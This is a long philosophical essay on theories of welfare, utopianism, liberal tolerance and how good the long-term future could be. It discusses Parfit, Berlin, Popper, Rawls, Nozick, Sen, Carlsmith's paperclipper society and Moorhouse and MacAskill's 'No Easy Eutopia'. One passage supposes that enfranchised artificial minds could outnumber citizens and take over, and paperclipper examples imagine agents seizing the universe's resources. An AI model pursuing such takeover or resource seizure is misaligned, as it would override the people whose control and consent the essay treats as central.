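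This version is also a problem for preference theories. Fanciullo borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music and sees nothing good in what he does. Fanciullo thinks that doing this doesn't make the man better off, and that nothing could be good for a being with no feelings at all, at least in the way that things are good for us. A paperclipper without experiences would be in the same position. A supporter of the preference view can still count its preferences, but then she can't object to the flourishing view by saying that a good must engage the one who has it.

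Fanciullo's constraint also limits what the settlers can say about children they design to want only warm rooms and food. If concerts don't appeal to these children, forcing them to attend would do them no good. The settlers could say instead that it would have been better to have children who could enjoy music.

### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

Parfit suggested a way to combine hedonism with objective list theories in the appendix to *Reasons and Persons* that gave philosophers their usual division of theories of welfare. He thought that each side might have seen half of the truth. Perhaps pleasure in worthless things does us no good, and neither do knowledge and love if we take no pleasure in them. Robert Adams proposed in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999) that a person's good consists in enjoying what is excellent, and Shelly Kagan explored a similar theory in *Well-Being as Enjoying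 the Good* (2009).

We can illustrate the idea by multiplying how much a person enjoys something by how worthwhile it is. A violinist who plays superbly but is bored scores 0 × 9 = 0. The grass-counter enjoys himself enormously, but if counting grass has no worth, he scores 9 × 0 = 0. A botanist who loves her work might score 7 × 8 = 56. If a sadist's entertainment has negative worth, the onlookers who enjoy a beating score 5 × −6 = −30, so we don't need a separate filter to avoid counting their pleasure in the beating's favour. This is an example of Moore's principle, since neither enjoyment nor worth has value here without the other.

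Giving the grass-counter a zero seems harsh, and the same score would apply to anyone enjoying a warm bath. We could give every harmless pleasure a worth of 1, so that a year of counting grass scores 9. But then seven years of it score 63, which is more than the botanist's one year, and Parfit's problem of endless muzak returns. Pain also causes trouble. If being miserable counts as −8, a person who is miserable while doing work worth 9 scores −72, while someone equally miserable doing something worth 1 scores only −8. It is hard to believe that misery is so much worse for the person doing more worthwhile work. A hybrid theorist should probably treat pain separately, as bad for anyone who feels it.

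With these changes, the theory explains better than its rivals what is wrong with the warm rooms. The children enjoy their lives, and nobody should force them to go to a concert, but what they enjoy isn't worth very much. We can only make that judgement if we can say what *is* worth enjoying.

### How would we know what belongs on the list?

Moore thought we could recognise what is good by considering each thing on its own. He said that probably nobody who had asked himself the question had ever doubted that personal affection and the appreciation of beauty are good in themselves. Hedonists do doubt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore himself conceded late in life that C. L. Stevenson's rival theory, on which moral judgements express feelings and can't be true or false, had as good a claim to be true as his own. He soon returned to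 his old view and said he couldn't imagine why he had considered giving it up. If Moore could doubt whether there was anything for intuition to detect, we shouldn't trust our own intuitions the way we trust our eyesight.

Hurka's appeal to human nature seems more solid, because biology and psychology can tell us something about what humans are like, but it still seems to rely on a view about which parts of our nature are good. If we learned that cruelty was as essential to us as reason, few people would conclude that we ought to develop it, though they would still want to develop reason. The theory also offers little guidance on minds with a different nature. A paperclipper's nature is to make paperclips, and everyone else worries that it will develop that nature fully.

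We might instead look for agreement among people who have thought carefully and know the alternatives. John Stuart Mill used this kind of test. In a passage that *Utopia, for what?* quotes, he wrote that it is better to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question. Mill assumed that Socrates knows both sides, but Socrates has only been foolish for short periods as a philosopher and has never lived as a contented fool.

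Even if every thoughtful human agreed on the list of goods, we couldn't be sure whether they had all noticed the same truth or had inherited the same tastes from common ancestors. Agreement with minds that evolved separately would be better evidence of a shared truth, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect it, since he thinks most possible minds wouldn't even share our boredom. Agreement among all reflective minds would also fit preference theory, because their idealised preferences would then match the list.

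The preference theorist relies on intuition too. William James, Hare and Tomasik all relied at some point on a judgement that satisfying a wish is good, or that we should give everyone's wishes equal weight. But she needs fewer such judgements than someone with a list of goods, who has to defend each item and its weight relative to the others. Someone with such a list should be less confident in the whole list than in the claim that friendship is better than paperclips.

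### What if great goods conflict?

Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays that we can't have everything worth having, because liberty can conflict with equality, and mercy with justice. He credited Machiavelli with seeing that one person can't combine the boldness and pride of a good Roman citizen with Christian humility. Berlin thought the idea of a perfect world in which all good things exist together was incoherent, so better technology couldn't make such a world possible.

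Even enthusiasts for utopia disagree about what it should be like. Some want a society with hardly any secrets, while others want each person to control what anyone else can learn about them. Some want people to share a way of life and a common purpose, while others want them to live in radically different ways. If people could link their brains, we would have to decide whether merging into larger minds would be a deeper kind of love or would mean that the individuals who loved each other no longer existed.

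A large future could avoid some of these conflicts. One planet could have no secrets and another could have strict privacy, and people could choose where to live. But some goods depend on what the whole of a region or universe is like. The distant region can't be both entirely wild and home to a civilisation, and a universe that keeps every way of life going can't also be united by a single way of life.

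Berlin's argument counts against a single best world, but it doesn't mean that all worlds are equally good. Suppose we score three worlds for freedom and for community. The first gets 9 and 4, the second 4 and 9, and the third 3 and 3. Someone who can't say how much freedom is worth a unit of community can't rank the first two worlds, but she can say that both are better than the third. If the first world's community score rises to 5, she still can't rank it against the second. This shows that she didn't consider the two equal before, because then any improvement to the first would have made it better than the second.

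This means she can't use the scale on which Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures. If she can't rank the first two worlds, no single utility function represents her judgements, and she may not be able to say whether a future has 90 per cent of the value of the best one. She can still reject the paperclips, which score badly on everything on her list. But she has no argument from flourishing alone for choosing the settlers' civilisation over the conservationist's wilderness if each has a great good that the other lacks.

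### Is it elitist to rank lives?

*Utopia, for what?* is easy for critics of the flourishing view to attack. It discusses Eduardo Zugasti's novels about an artificial intelligence that keeps people content by shaping their desires. The essay's hero is a character from one of them, a lucid and unyielding President of the European Commission, and it argues that a true utopia should consist mostly of people like her. Readers who aren't like her may wonder what would happen to them.

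We can rank lives without ranking people's claims to help or respect. A doctor can think a poet's life contains more of what is worth having than a gambler's and still treat whichever of them is more seriously ill first. The preference view also ranks lives if we use it as a theory of welfare. It puts the contented table-leg carver above a scientist who never finds the cure she was looking for, and some people will find that ranking just as insulting.

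The charge is stronger against perfectionists who care only about the greatest achievements. Rawls attributed such a view to Nietzsche, who thought humanity should work to produce great individuals. On this view, one Mozart and a million servants are better than a million good amateur musicians. Hurka's theory counts everyone's achievements and often favours sharing resources widely, because a first year of lessons usually does more for a beginner than a twentieth year does for a master. But this depends on how people learn, and it wouldn't hold for minds like Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries.

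Parfit's version is harder to defend when people are in need. If any change that loses one of the best things in life is a change for the worse, then it would be worse to close the last opera house on Earth to feed a million hungry people. His comparison with world Z doesn't commit us to that, because nobody in Z is hungry or in pain. We can say that no amount of muzak makes up for the loss of Mozart and still give relieving serious suffering priority over both.

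A person with a severe intellectual disability may never understand a scientific law or carry out a complicated plan, so Hurka's measures would give her life a low score, however much she loves her family and enjoys her days. That is a good reason to prefer a broader list of goods, which can include love and enjoyment alongside knowledge without having to explain every item by the use of reason. But the broader list still ranks lives, because if understanding is good for people, someone who can't have it is missing something, as all of us may be missing the goods that Bostrom thinks we lack the faculties to perceive.

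## May a vision of utopia be imposed on those who reject it?

Suppose the settler is right that a civilisation in the distant region would be better than a wilderness, and the conservationist has heard every reason for thinking so and still says no. A surgeon may know that an operation would give a patient many more good years, but most of us think she must not operate if he refuses. Unless the settler is an act-utilitarian, she likewise needs more than the promise of a better future to justify clearing the conservationist's forest.

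After the Second World War, the philosophers Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin tried to explain how people with generous ideals could end up killing for them.

### Popper and Berlin against the perfect society

In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, Popper argued that utopianism leads to violence however kind the planners are. Utopians, in his sense, start from an idea that seems like common sense, that we act rationally only if we choose good means to some end. They conclude that rational politics must first fix the final end, a detailed picture of the ideal society, and then work out the steps that lead there.

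We can't determine scientifically which final end to choose. If settlers and conservationists disagree about the ideal region, no experiment will show who is right, and argument may not persuade either side. A planner who needs a fixed aim therefore has to win her rivals over or crush them. Her plan may also take generations, during which people's ideas change. If a settler's grandchildren decide they want trees, fifty years of clearing forest will only have taken them further from their goal. To keep the aim fixed, the planner has to suppress criticism and, Popper thought, as much of the memory of the alternatives as she can.

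Karl Popper advised governments to fight concrete evils such as poverty and disease, and to leave happiness to private effort. People who can't agree about the ideal society can often agree that an epidemic is terrible, because they have suffered from it or met others who have. He also denied that we may make one generation miserable to make later generations happy, however many of them would benefit. Otherwise each later generation would have to sacrifice itself for the one after it.

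Popper's argument works best against a planner with one detailed design for everybody. It has less force against a settler who expects to change her mind and builds what her grandchildren can undo. People can also disagree about evils as much as they do about ideals. Tomasik and the conservationists, for example, disagree about whether to reduce wild animal suffering by shrinking the wilderness.

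A government that aims only to fight misery can be ruthless too. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering, and who had a weapon that could painlessly destroy the human race, would have a duty to use it. Popper's advice rules this out, because he wanted direct measures that people could discuss and agree on. But that requirement comes from his limits on how governments pursue their aims, not from his preference for fighting evils over promoting goods.

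In *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, an extract from his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) blamed utopian tyranny on the belief that all good things must ultimately fit together in a final solution to human problems. If great goods never conflicted, nobody would have to choose between them, and the freedom to choose would lose its importance. Any loss of freedom on the way to such a state would then seem justified. Berlin thought that some of history's most merciless tyrants had sincerely reasoned this way. He believed that great goods do conflict, and that people would therefore always need the freedom these tyrants took away.

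A planner can accept that no perfect state is possible and still think her plan would improve on the present so much that she may force it on people. Berlin's pluralism doesn't clearly forbid this. If freedom and community are both great goods and neither ranks above the other, a ruler who imposes community on everyone hasn't obviously made a mistake about value. Berlin thought it more humane to leave people room to choose, but he didn't think freedom should always take priority. His view also gives ideals of the good life some role in politics. He noted that we compel children to go to school and forbid public executions, and that we justify these restrictions by our idea of a fulfilled human life.

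### Should a government take sides about the good life?

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls gave the state much less scope to promote an ideal of how to live. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it or what they would think worth living for. If they agreed that the state should promote excellence above all, they might later find that they had agreed to sacrifice their own religion or way of life to an ideal they rejected. Rawls thought they would refuse this risk and insist on equal liberty.

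John Rawls didn't deny that some achievements are finer than others. In his view, opera lovers may build an opera house with their own money, but may not make others pay without their agreement just because opera is excellent. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he added that people can think carefully and in good faith and still disagree about how to live, so a government shouldn't expect them all to accept one ideal.

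Many philosophers have concluded that the state should be neutral between ideals of the good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) sets out several versions of this principle. On one version, the state may promote an ideal only if the people under its authority consent. On another, it may do so if there is a consensus that the ideal is good. A state whose citizens nearly all shared a religion could then promote that religion, which hardly seems neutral. On a third, officials shouldn't justify their policies by appealing to ideals that reasonable people dispute, but they could still promote a religion on the grounds that it keeps the peace.

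Perfectionists think the state may promote good ways of living even when people disagree about them. They often say that it can't avoid doing so, since schools must choose which subjects to teach and the law must define marriage. A supporter of neutrality can reply that a policy may favour one way of life without being justified on the grounds that this way of life is better. For example, a city might build a park to improve people's health, even though joggers will enjoy it more than drivers will. It is harder to find a neutral justification for turning an empty region into a city or keeping it as a forest, because the dispute is mostly about which is worth having.

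Joseph Raz defended a liberal form of perfectionism in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He worried that a strictly neutral state would let many valued parts of a culture die out. He also counted autonomy among the goods a state should promote. Raz understood autonomy as being part author of one's own life, and Colburn also treats it as a foundation for liberalism. Autonomy requires a range of worthwhile options, which nobody can create alone. A child can't choose to become a violinist in a place with no violins, teachers or concerts, so a government that promotes autonomy has a reason to support music.

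Autonomy also gives the government a reason not to force music on anyone, since people under compulsion have less say in their own lives. Raz thought the state could subsidise good options and discourage bad ones, but shouldn't use criminal punishment to stop people from doing worthless things that harm nobody. In the encyclopedia entry *Perfectionism*, Hurka (2021) likewise says that perfectionism favours liberty if it counts autonomy as a good.

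If autonomy is just one good among others, though, the other goods can outweigh it. Suppose a compulsory civilisation scores 9 for art and learning and 1 for autonomy, while a voluntary one scores 4 for art and learning and 5 for autonomy. The compulsory one has the higher total, 10 to 9. To rule out compulsion, a perfectionist has to hold that autonomy is also a limit on what we may do to people, as well as a good to promote.

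Steven Wall, who defends Raz's position in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, has proposed a restricted kind of neutrality. If people in a society hold several ideals that can't be rationally ranked, a state that promotes the good should support those ideals even-handedly. Under this rule, if the civilisation and the wilderness each have a great good that the other lacks, the government should treat the settlers and the conservationists alike, but it may still refuse to support the paperclippers.

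Some critics think that imposing a vision of utopia would disrespect the people who reject it. According to Charles Larmore, respecting people as rational beings means basing political principles on reasons they can accept as well as we can. Raz and others reply that we can respect someone without respecting her opinions, since she is able to revise them. They think officials who openly explain why they favour an ideal treat her as someone who can think. Nussbaum objects that beliefs about the meaning of life are so important to people that a government which disparages those beliefs treats the people themselves as less than equal.

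The perfectionist's reply assumes that good reasons could in principle change the other person's mind. This may be true of the conservationist, but probably not of the paperclipper. If the government explained its reasons before melting down the paperclipper's stock, the explanation would make no difference. We might still be justified in overruling the paperclipper, but not because we had respected its ability to respond to our reasons.

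### Nozick's framework for utopias

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick suggested that nobody needs to choose one utopia for everybody. He distinguished three kinds of utopians. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into one kind of community, missionary utopians try to persuade everyone to live in it, and existential utopians only want it to exist somewhere, for whoever wishes to join. His framework allows missionary and existential utopianism but not the imperialistic kind.

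He introduced the framework with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like and fill it with anyone you like, but its inhabitants can do the same. If you create a world where everyone is your servant, they will leave for worlds of their own. A world will last only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world where they would rather live. To keep the others, you have to offer them something worth staying for, and they have to do the same for you. You can't expect to get more from such a world than the others gain from having you there.

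In real life we can't create worlds by imagining them, so Nozick proposed a minimal state that protects people's rights and leaves them free to form, join and leave communities. A community's rules could be very strict. One might require its members to practise the violin at dawn, and another might ban music. Nozick thought people were too different for one community to suit them all, and too complicated for anyone to design the best one in advance. He thought we would learn more by letting people try many communities and abandon the ones that fail.

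A right to leave protects people only if they can leave. A girl who has never heard of another way of life, or can't afford the trip to another star, gains little from it. Nozick admitted that children were a difficult case and said someone would have to make sure they knew about the alternatives. That would help the girl, but not the children designed to want only warm rooms and food, because they would stay anyway.

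The framework also can't satisfy everyone who has an ideal. The conservationist wants this forest to stay standing, and moving to a pleasant village of people who like forests won't satisfy him.

### Two readers and one book

Adding up people's wishes, as the preference view requires, can be very intrusive, even though a planner who does only this has no ideal of her own to impose, as a utopian does. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, mentions people who want to choose the colour of their own walls, or whether to sleep on their backs or their bellies. Suppose a woman wants pink walls with a strength of 5, while sixty neighbours each want her to have white ones with a strength of 0.1. White wins by 6 to 5. Similarly, if ten billion people each slightly dislike a remote settlement's religion, their wishes could outweigh those of everyone who lives there.

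Sen's paper shows that the problem isn't only about adding. Personal freedom can even conflict with the principle that we should choose what everybody prefers, which doesn't require us to compare the strength of anyone's wishes. He considered three conditions on a method for ranking outcomes:

1. The method works whatever preferences people have (unrestricted domain).
2. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher (the weak Pareto principle).
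3. At least two people each have some personal matter to decide. This means that for each of them there is at least one pair of outcomes, such as two that differ only in the colour of her walls, that society ranks as she does (minimal liberalism).

Sen proved that no method can meet all three conditions and always avoid cycles, in which society ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. The prude and the lewd man, who have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them, show how such a cycle arises.

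| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the choice is between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only the prude's reading is at stake, so he decides, and he would rather nobody read it. If the choice is between the lewd man reading it and nobody reading it, the lewd man decides, and he would rather read it. Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by the Pareto principle society must prefer that too.

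Society therefore ranks the prude reading the book above the lewd man reading it, the lewd man reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above the prude reading it. Whichever of the three outcomes we choose, society ranks another higher.

A supporter of the preference view can't escape by giving up the first condition and assuming that people don't have such intrusive wishes, because she counts wishes whatever they are for. Sen thought the Pareto principle should sometimes give way. The lewd man, for example, might love the prude to read the book but also think that this is the prude's business and that his own wish shouldn't count.

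Nozick rejected the third condition as an account of rights. He thought that a right removes certain choices from society's control and leaves society to rank the remaining options, rather than ranking outcomes for society. The prude decides whether he reads the book, and nobody needs to place his decision in an overall ranking. The two men could still sign a contract in which the prude agrees to read the book and the lewd man agrees not to. But to enforce it, somebody would have to check that the prude was really reading and not just turning the pages.

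A different account of freedom may not help. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a person is free when nobody has the power to interfere with her arbitrarily, so she is unfree if someone has that power, even if they never use it. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this kind of freedom leads to a version of the same paradox.

A supporter of the preference view who wants to protect the woman with pink walls therefore has to say that the walls are *hers* to paint. The supporter can't learn this by counting the neighbours' wishes, because she is trying to decide whether those wishes should count.

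### People who like paperclips

The idea that some things are a person's own business is central to Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy*. Carlsmith imagines a liberal society like ours that also includes humans who like paperclips. They are kind and cooperative and meticulously obey the law, but they spend most of their money on making paperclips. They stack boxes of paperclips in their gardens, and the rich ones own warehouses full of them.

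Carlsmith doesn't think their neighbours have much to complain about. Other people in the society collect stamps, listen to noise music or watch bad television while drunk, and liberals leave them alone too. He defines a meddling preference as a wish about what someone else does within their own sphere, which includes their body and property. A liberal can have plenty of meddling preferences but doesn't use force to satisfy them, even if they think the warehouses are a terrible waste.

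Carlsmith thinks both utilitarians and people with grander ideals find this hard to accept, because they usually judge the world as a whole. If all that matters is how much pleasure there is, human bodies are an inefficient use of matter, and a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would have a reason to replace us with something that produces more. Someone who wants the universe to contain as much beauty or understanding as possible has a similar reason. He argues that such a planner would be as dangerous to us as a paperclipper, even if her goal is much more attractive.

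Carlsmith's alternative is to be "nice". In his example, you wake up in an alien civilisation and are strong enough to kill everyone. The aliens don't want to die, and Carlsmith thinks this is itself a reason not to kill them, whatever you think of their other wishes. He would also help them on their own terms when he could do so easily. So he gives other agents' preferences some weight in themselves, but he still rejects the preference view because of what it implies about sadists, paperclippers and possible people. These positions are compatible, because a wish not to be killed can matter a lot even if not every wish for paperclips gives us a duty to make some.

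This position is more moderate than either of the two views, and less precise. Carlsmith admits that an ethics of boundaries has to say what belongs to whom, and that philosophers have argued about property for centuries. He asks whether a government may tax rich people who like paperclips to help many more poor people who want staples. Respect for property alone doesn't answer this, and a government that approved the tax would have to decide how far the wishes of the poor limit what the rich may keep.

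### Where does tolerance stop?

Even tolerant societies forbid parents to torture their children at home. Carlsmith doesn't think this makes liberals hypocrites, because they usually intervene in one person's private sphere to protect someone else's, in this case the children's. The same principle may apply to a home computer if people become able to create minds on it that can suffer.

Carlsmith notices that Eliezer Yudkowsky often relies on cruelty when he wants readers to sympathise with taking over another civilisation. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans discover aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children, and decide to intervene. Far fewer readers would have wanted a war if the aliens had only been using their resources to make paperclips. Carlsmith thinks that someone who woke up among peaceful paperclippers, whose civilisation contained no suffering and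 hardly any happiness, should mostly leave them alone. That person could look for another planet to build something better on, but shouldn't seize the paperclippers' factories.

Popper set a limit of this kind in 1947. He thought that tolerating the intolerant without qualification would destroy both tolerance and ourselves, and that we need institutions to distinguish attack from defence. A paperclipper that comes to melt down the settlers' homes is an attacker they may fight, but one that is filling its own warehouse is not, even though both want the same thing.

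Neglect is harder to judge than cruelty. Suppose a couple on a remote farm feed their daughter well and never hurt her, but don't teach her to read. She is content and has never asked for lessons. If we send a teacher despite the couple's protests, we do so because we think she is missing something important, and she can't yet tell us whether she agrees. Even if we only want to protect the choices she will have as an adult, we have to decide which choices are worth protecting, since no school can prepare a child for every possible life. Most people would make that decision by putting reading ahead of, for example, making paperclips.

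So a liberal's line between a private hobby and neglect depends partly on her idea of a good life. Carlsmith accepts this and doesn't claim that tolerance is neutral. But making these judgements gives people much less power than planning everyone's ideal life would. Nearly everyone, including people who disagree about almost everything else, thinks children need to learn, and once the girl is grown she can ignore books altogether.

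### Galaxies that nobody owns

Carlsmith then supposes that the people who like paperclips are smarter, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else. Without breaking any laws, they become the most powerful group on Earth and are set to decide what happens to most of the reachable universe. Everyone else is safe and has far more space and wealth than people have today, but nearly all the galaxies will become paperclips.

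He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but not wrong in the way that killing people and taking their things is wrong, because distant galaxies don't belong to us. He compares the contest to one country racing another to settle uninhabited land, rather than to a country defending itself from invasion. We may compete with the other group and try to persuade them, but we lack the justification for violence that we would have against an invader. He argues that if different values were enough to justify violence, we could have peace only by making everyone want the same things.

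Since nobody owns the galaxies yet, we can't decide who should have them just by respecting property rights. Suppose we give every person an equal share. Suppose also that people who like paperclips are now a tenth of the population, but their numbers double each generation while everyone else's stay the same. After four generations there are sixteen of them for every nine other people, so they get 64 per cent of the galaxies. If we instead let whoever reaches a galaxy first keep it, the fastest builders get the most galaxies.

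A rule that gives a galaxy to whoever arrives first also favours people who want to use it over people who want to leave it alone. A conservationist has to reach it before anyone else and guard it forever, while a settler or a paperclipper only has to succeed once. The conservationist could fairly say that leaving everyone free to take unclaimed space means deciding against him, but a ban on all settlement would be just as unfair to the others.

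Tolerance is also harder to defend at this scale. Many people think that we shouldn't violate someone's rights for a slightly better outcome, but that we may when enough is at stake, such as a thousand lives. Carlsmith points out that this compromise does little to restrain a utilitarian with cosmic ambitions, since the value of filling galaxies with joy will soon exceed any ordinary threshold. If the settler accepts the compromise and thinks that the paperclips would waste billions of galaxies, she may conclude that she can attack. To avoid this, she has to treat some rights as absolute, or deny that unbuilt civilisations matter enough to outweigh them. Both are difficult for someone who also thinks that losing those civilisations would be a catastrophe.

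Another question is who should take part in such decisions. Yudkowsky proposed, partly for reasons of fairness, that programmers who controlled an all-powerful machine should have it carry out what all of humanity would want on reflection, not just what they themselves would want. Carlsmith argues that if we already share the world with artificial minds that matter morally, fairness is a reason to include them too. If we could exclude them because their values would make the future worse by our standards, the programmers could exclude most of humanity, and eventually everyone but themselves, for the same reason.

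Carlsmith doesn't think respecting boundaries is enough for a good future. Everyone could keep their property and obey every law while love, joy and even consciousness gradually disappeared. To prevent that, some people who care about these things would need enough power to preserve them. This gives the settler a good reason to build her civilisation and encourage others to join, but it doesn't entitle her to clear the conservationist's land.

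### Gebru and Torres on longtermism

Longtermists think improving the far future is one of the most important things we can do. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that longtermism belongs to a family of utopian movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. They trace these movements to early twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to perfect the human race. In their view, the same kind of ambition now drives companies to build machines that could do almost any intellectual work. The companies promise a utopia for everyone, but their systems concentrate power and harm people who are already badly off. Gebru and Torres would rather developers made tools for specific tasks, which others can test.

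Torres has also argued that longtermists' calculations could excuse terrible acts. Suppose a good future would contain a billion billion people. Raising the probability of this future by one in a billion then adds a billion lives on average. If we only count expected lives, killing a million people to do it would be permissible. Singer, himself a utilitarian, warned in 2021 that concentrating on humanity's survival can make present problems look tiny and seem to justify almost anything.

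Longtermists have replied that they don't think the end justifies every means. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that calculations in favour of doing harm for the greater good are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would lead to the best outcome. The second reason gives people more protection, because someone who relies only on the first must accept doing harm in the rare cases where the calculation is correct, and a fanatic will always believe that his own case is one of them.

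Many longtermists also say they have no blueprint. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then think at length about what to do with the future. Popper objected to planners who fix the final aim in advance, so his argument doesn't apply directly to this proposal. But somebody would have to stop people from settling the galaxies before this reflection was finished. Preventing extinction might require a lot of control too. In 2019 Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance as a possible way to stop individuals from using very destructive technologies.

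The historical charge has some basis. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that transhumanist ideas also have a long history on the political left, and that critics had lumped together people who disagree with each other. We can't tell from an idea's origins whether its present supporters would force it on anyone. Adults can refuse a clinic's offer of a longer life, unlike the people eugenicists sterilised against their will.

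Gebru and Torres have a stronger case when people can't refuse. A person can turn down a treatment, but she can't opt out of a world with extremely powerful machines, and hardly any of the people these machines would affect have had a say in whether companies should build them. Like many of the planners whom Popper criticised, the builders may sincerely expect everyone to benefit. Popper thought those planners should have been willing to fail to persuade people rather than go ahead without their agreement.

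## Can the future be shared between the two views?

People who disagree about the best future might divide the universe between them. The reachable universe holds about 20 billion galaxies, so settlers, conservationists and even paperclippers could each have far more than anyone has today. Nobody would have to impose a utopia on anyone else. Whether they should be satisfied with their shares depends on how good a future can be when only some of it goes the way they want.

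In *No Easy Eutopia*, published in August 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most pleasant futures fall far short of the best ones. They test this with a future they call common-sense utopia, in which about a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth's wild places have recovered, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. An "easygoing liberal", in their phrase, would say this is about as good as things can get, because people have plenty and can live as they like.

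On their scale, extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1, so we measure common-sense utopia by asking which gambles between the two would be better than having it for certain. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the essay, compares a certain common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of a truly best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. The authors' intuitions strongly favour the certain utopia, but they end up distrusting them. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.1, the gamble is better. We should then hope for the gamble, but it might still be wrong to take such a risk on everyone's behalf.

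### What could be wrong with a happy world?

People often fail to notice what is wrong with their own society. Slavery and the subjugation of women lasted for thousands of years, and often even the victims didn't think them wrong. Today, people with many different moral outlooks think something terrible is happening in the world, though they disagree about what it is. Opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the children who die of preventable diseases, and others to the tens of billions of animals on factory farms.

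A common-sense utopia could have flaws of this kind. Its citizens might own artificial minds that enjoy their work but could have had much better lives. If the citizens instead gave these minds the vote, the minds might soon outnumber them and take over, which would be a disaster if human values matter in a special way. The citizens might also ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. In each case, people could be content and never realise that they had lost something.

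In the toy model that multiplies five random factors between 0 and 1, the average future scores about 0.03, and about one in 65 scores above 0.24. A future can do well on almost every factor and still score close to zero. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99, 0.87 and 0.03 average 0.78, but their product is about 0.02.

The model leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, because factors between 0 and 1 can't have a negative product. In the April 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the same forum, a reader complained that the authors assume the future will be good on balance. Moorhouse answered that they had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely.

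To repair the model, we would have to subtract bad things separately rather than just let the factors fall below zero. If a future scored −0.5 for happiness and −0.5 for freedom, multiplying would give 0.25, so taking away miserable people's freedom could count as an improvement. If we did subtract bad things separately, a great civilisation that also contained many miserable minds could be worth less than nothing, which makes it riskier to let each group do as it likes with its part of the universe.

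Another reader, commenting on the summary, objected that if value is extremely fragile, trying to improve the future is nearly hopeless. With a hundred factors, the average future is worth 1/2¹⁰⁰, and doubling this by perfecting one factor still leaves it practically at zero. MacAskill replied that the objection works for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, where perfecting one raises the average from about 0.03 to 0.06. He added that we might also make a difference in a world where everything else had already gone right.

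Moorhouse points out that a future with a score as low as a hundred-thousandth of the best one needn't be bleak, because the joy and discovery in it would be real and might far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. So someone who is content with common-sense utopia is right about how good it is, even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that she underestimates how much better things could be.

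### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if, on that view, a wide range of futures are nearly as good as the best, and fussy if hardly any are. As a rough test, a view is fussy if there is less than a 1 per cent chance of a future worth more than 0.5 when nobody makes a serious effort to bring about whatever is best.

On linear views, each parcel of resources adds value regardless of what happens elsewhere. A near-best future must then meet two demanding conditions. It has to use most of the reachable galaxies, and it has to use them for the right thing. Some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. The arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Suppose it produces 100 units of value per star and every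 other use produces at most 1. A civilisation that puts a tenth of its stars to the best use and the rest to the next best averages at most 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 units per star, about 11 per cent of the maximum.

The evidence that the best uses are so much better than the rest comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he meant it literally. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. It's hard to know what we can learn from such reports about minds very different from ours. The conclusion is more plausible for the preference view if we count satisfied agents, because lamp minds take so few resources to make.

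We could avoid this by saying that value has an upper limit, so that extra galaxies matter less and less. But the limit has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. A limit on the value of the whole universe makes little practical difference, because there may be a vast number of alien civilisations. Humanity could then add only a little to an enormous total, and its last galaxy would add about as much as its first.

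Even then, much depends on how we combine goods and bads. Suppose we total them separately and put a limit on each. If one star system of happy people takes us halfway to the upper limit, one star system of misery should take us halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation spread over all 10²² reachable stars would score about 1 for goods, almost the maximum, but it would lose 0.5 if just one of its star systems were miserable. On this view, a near-best future must contain essentially nothing bad.

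Suppose instead that we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit. A million galaxies of misery can then cancel a million galaxies of joy, for a score of 0. Adding one happy star system raises the score to 0.5. It's strange that such a small addition could turn a future no better than extinction into one halfway to the best. A reader of the summary suggested multiplying people's average welfare by a number that grows ever more slowly with the size of the population, since one more star system would hardly change either factor. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem, but said that we would still have to ignore the rest of the universe, and that early extinction would probably count as very good.

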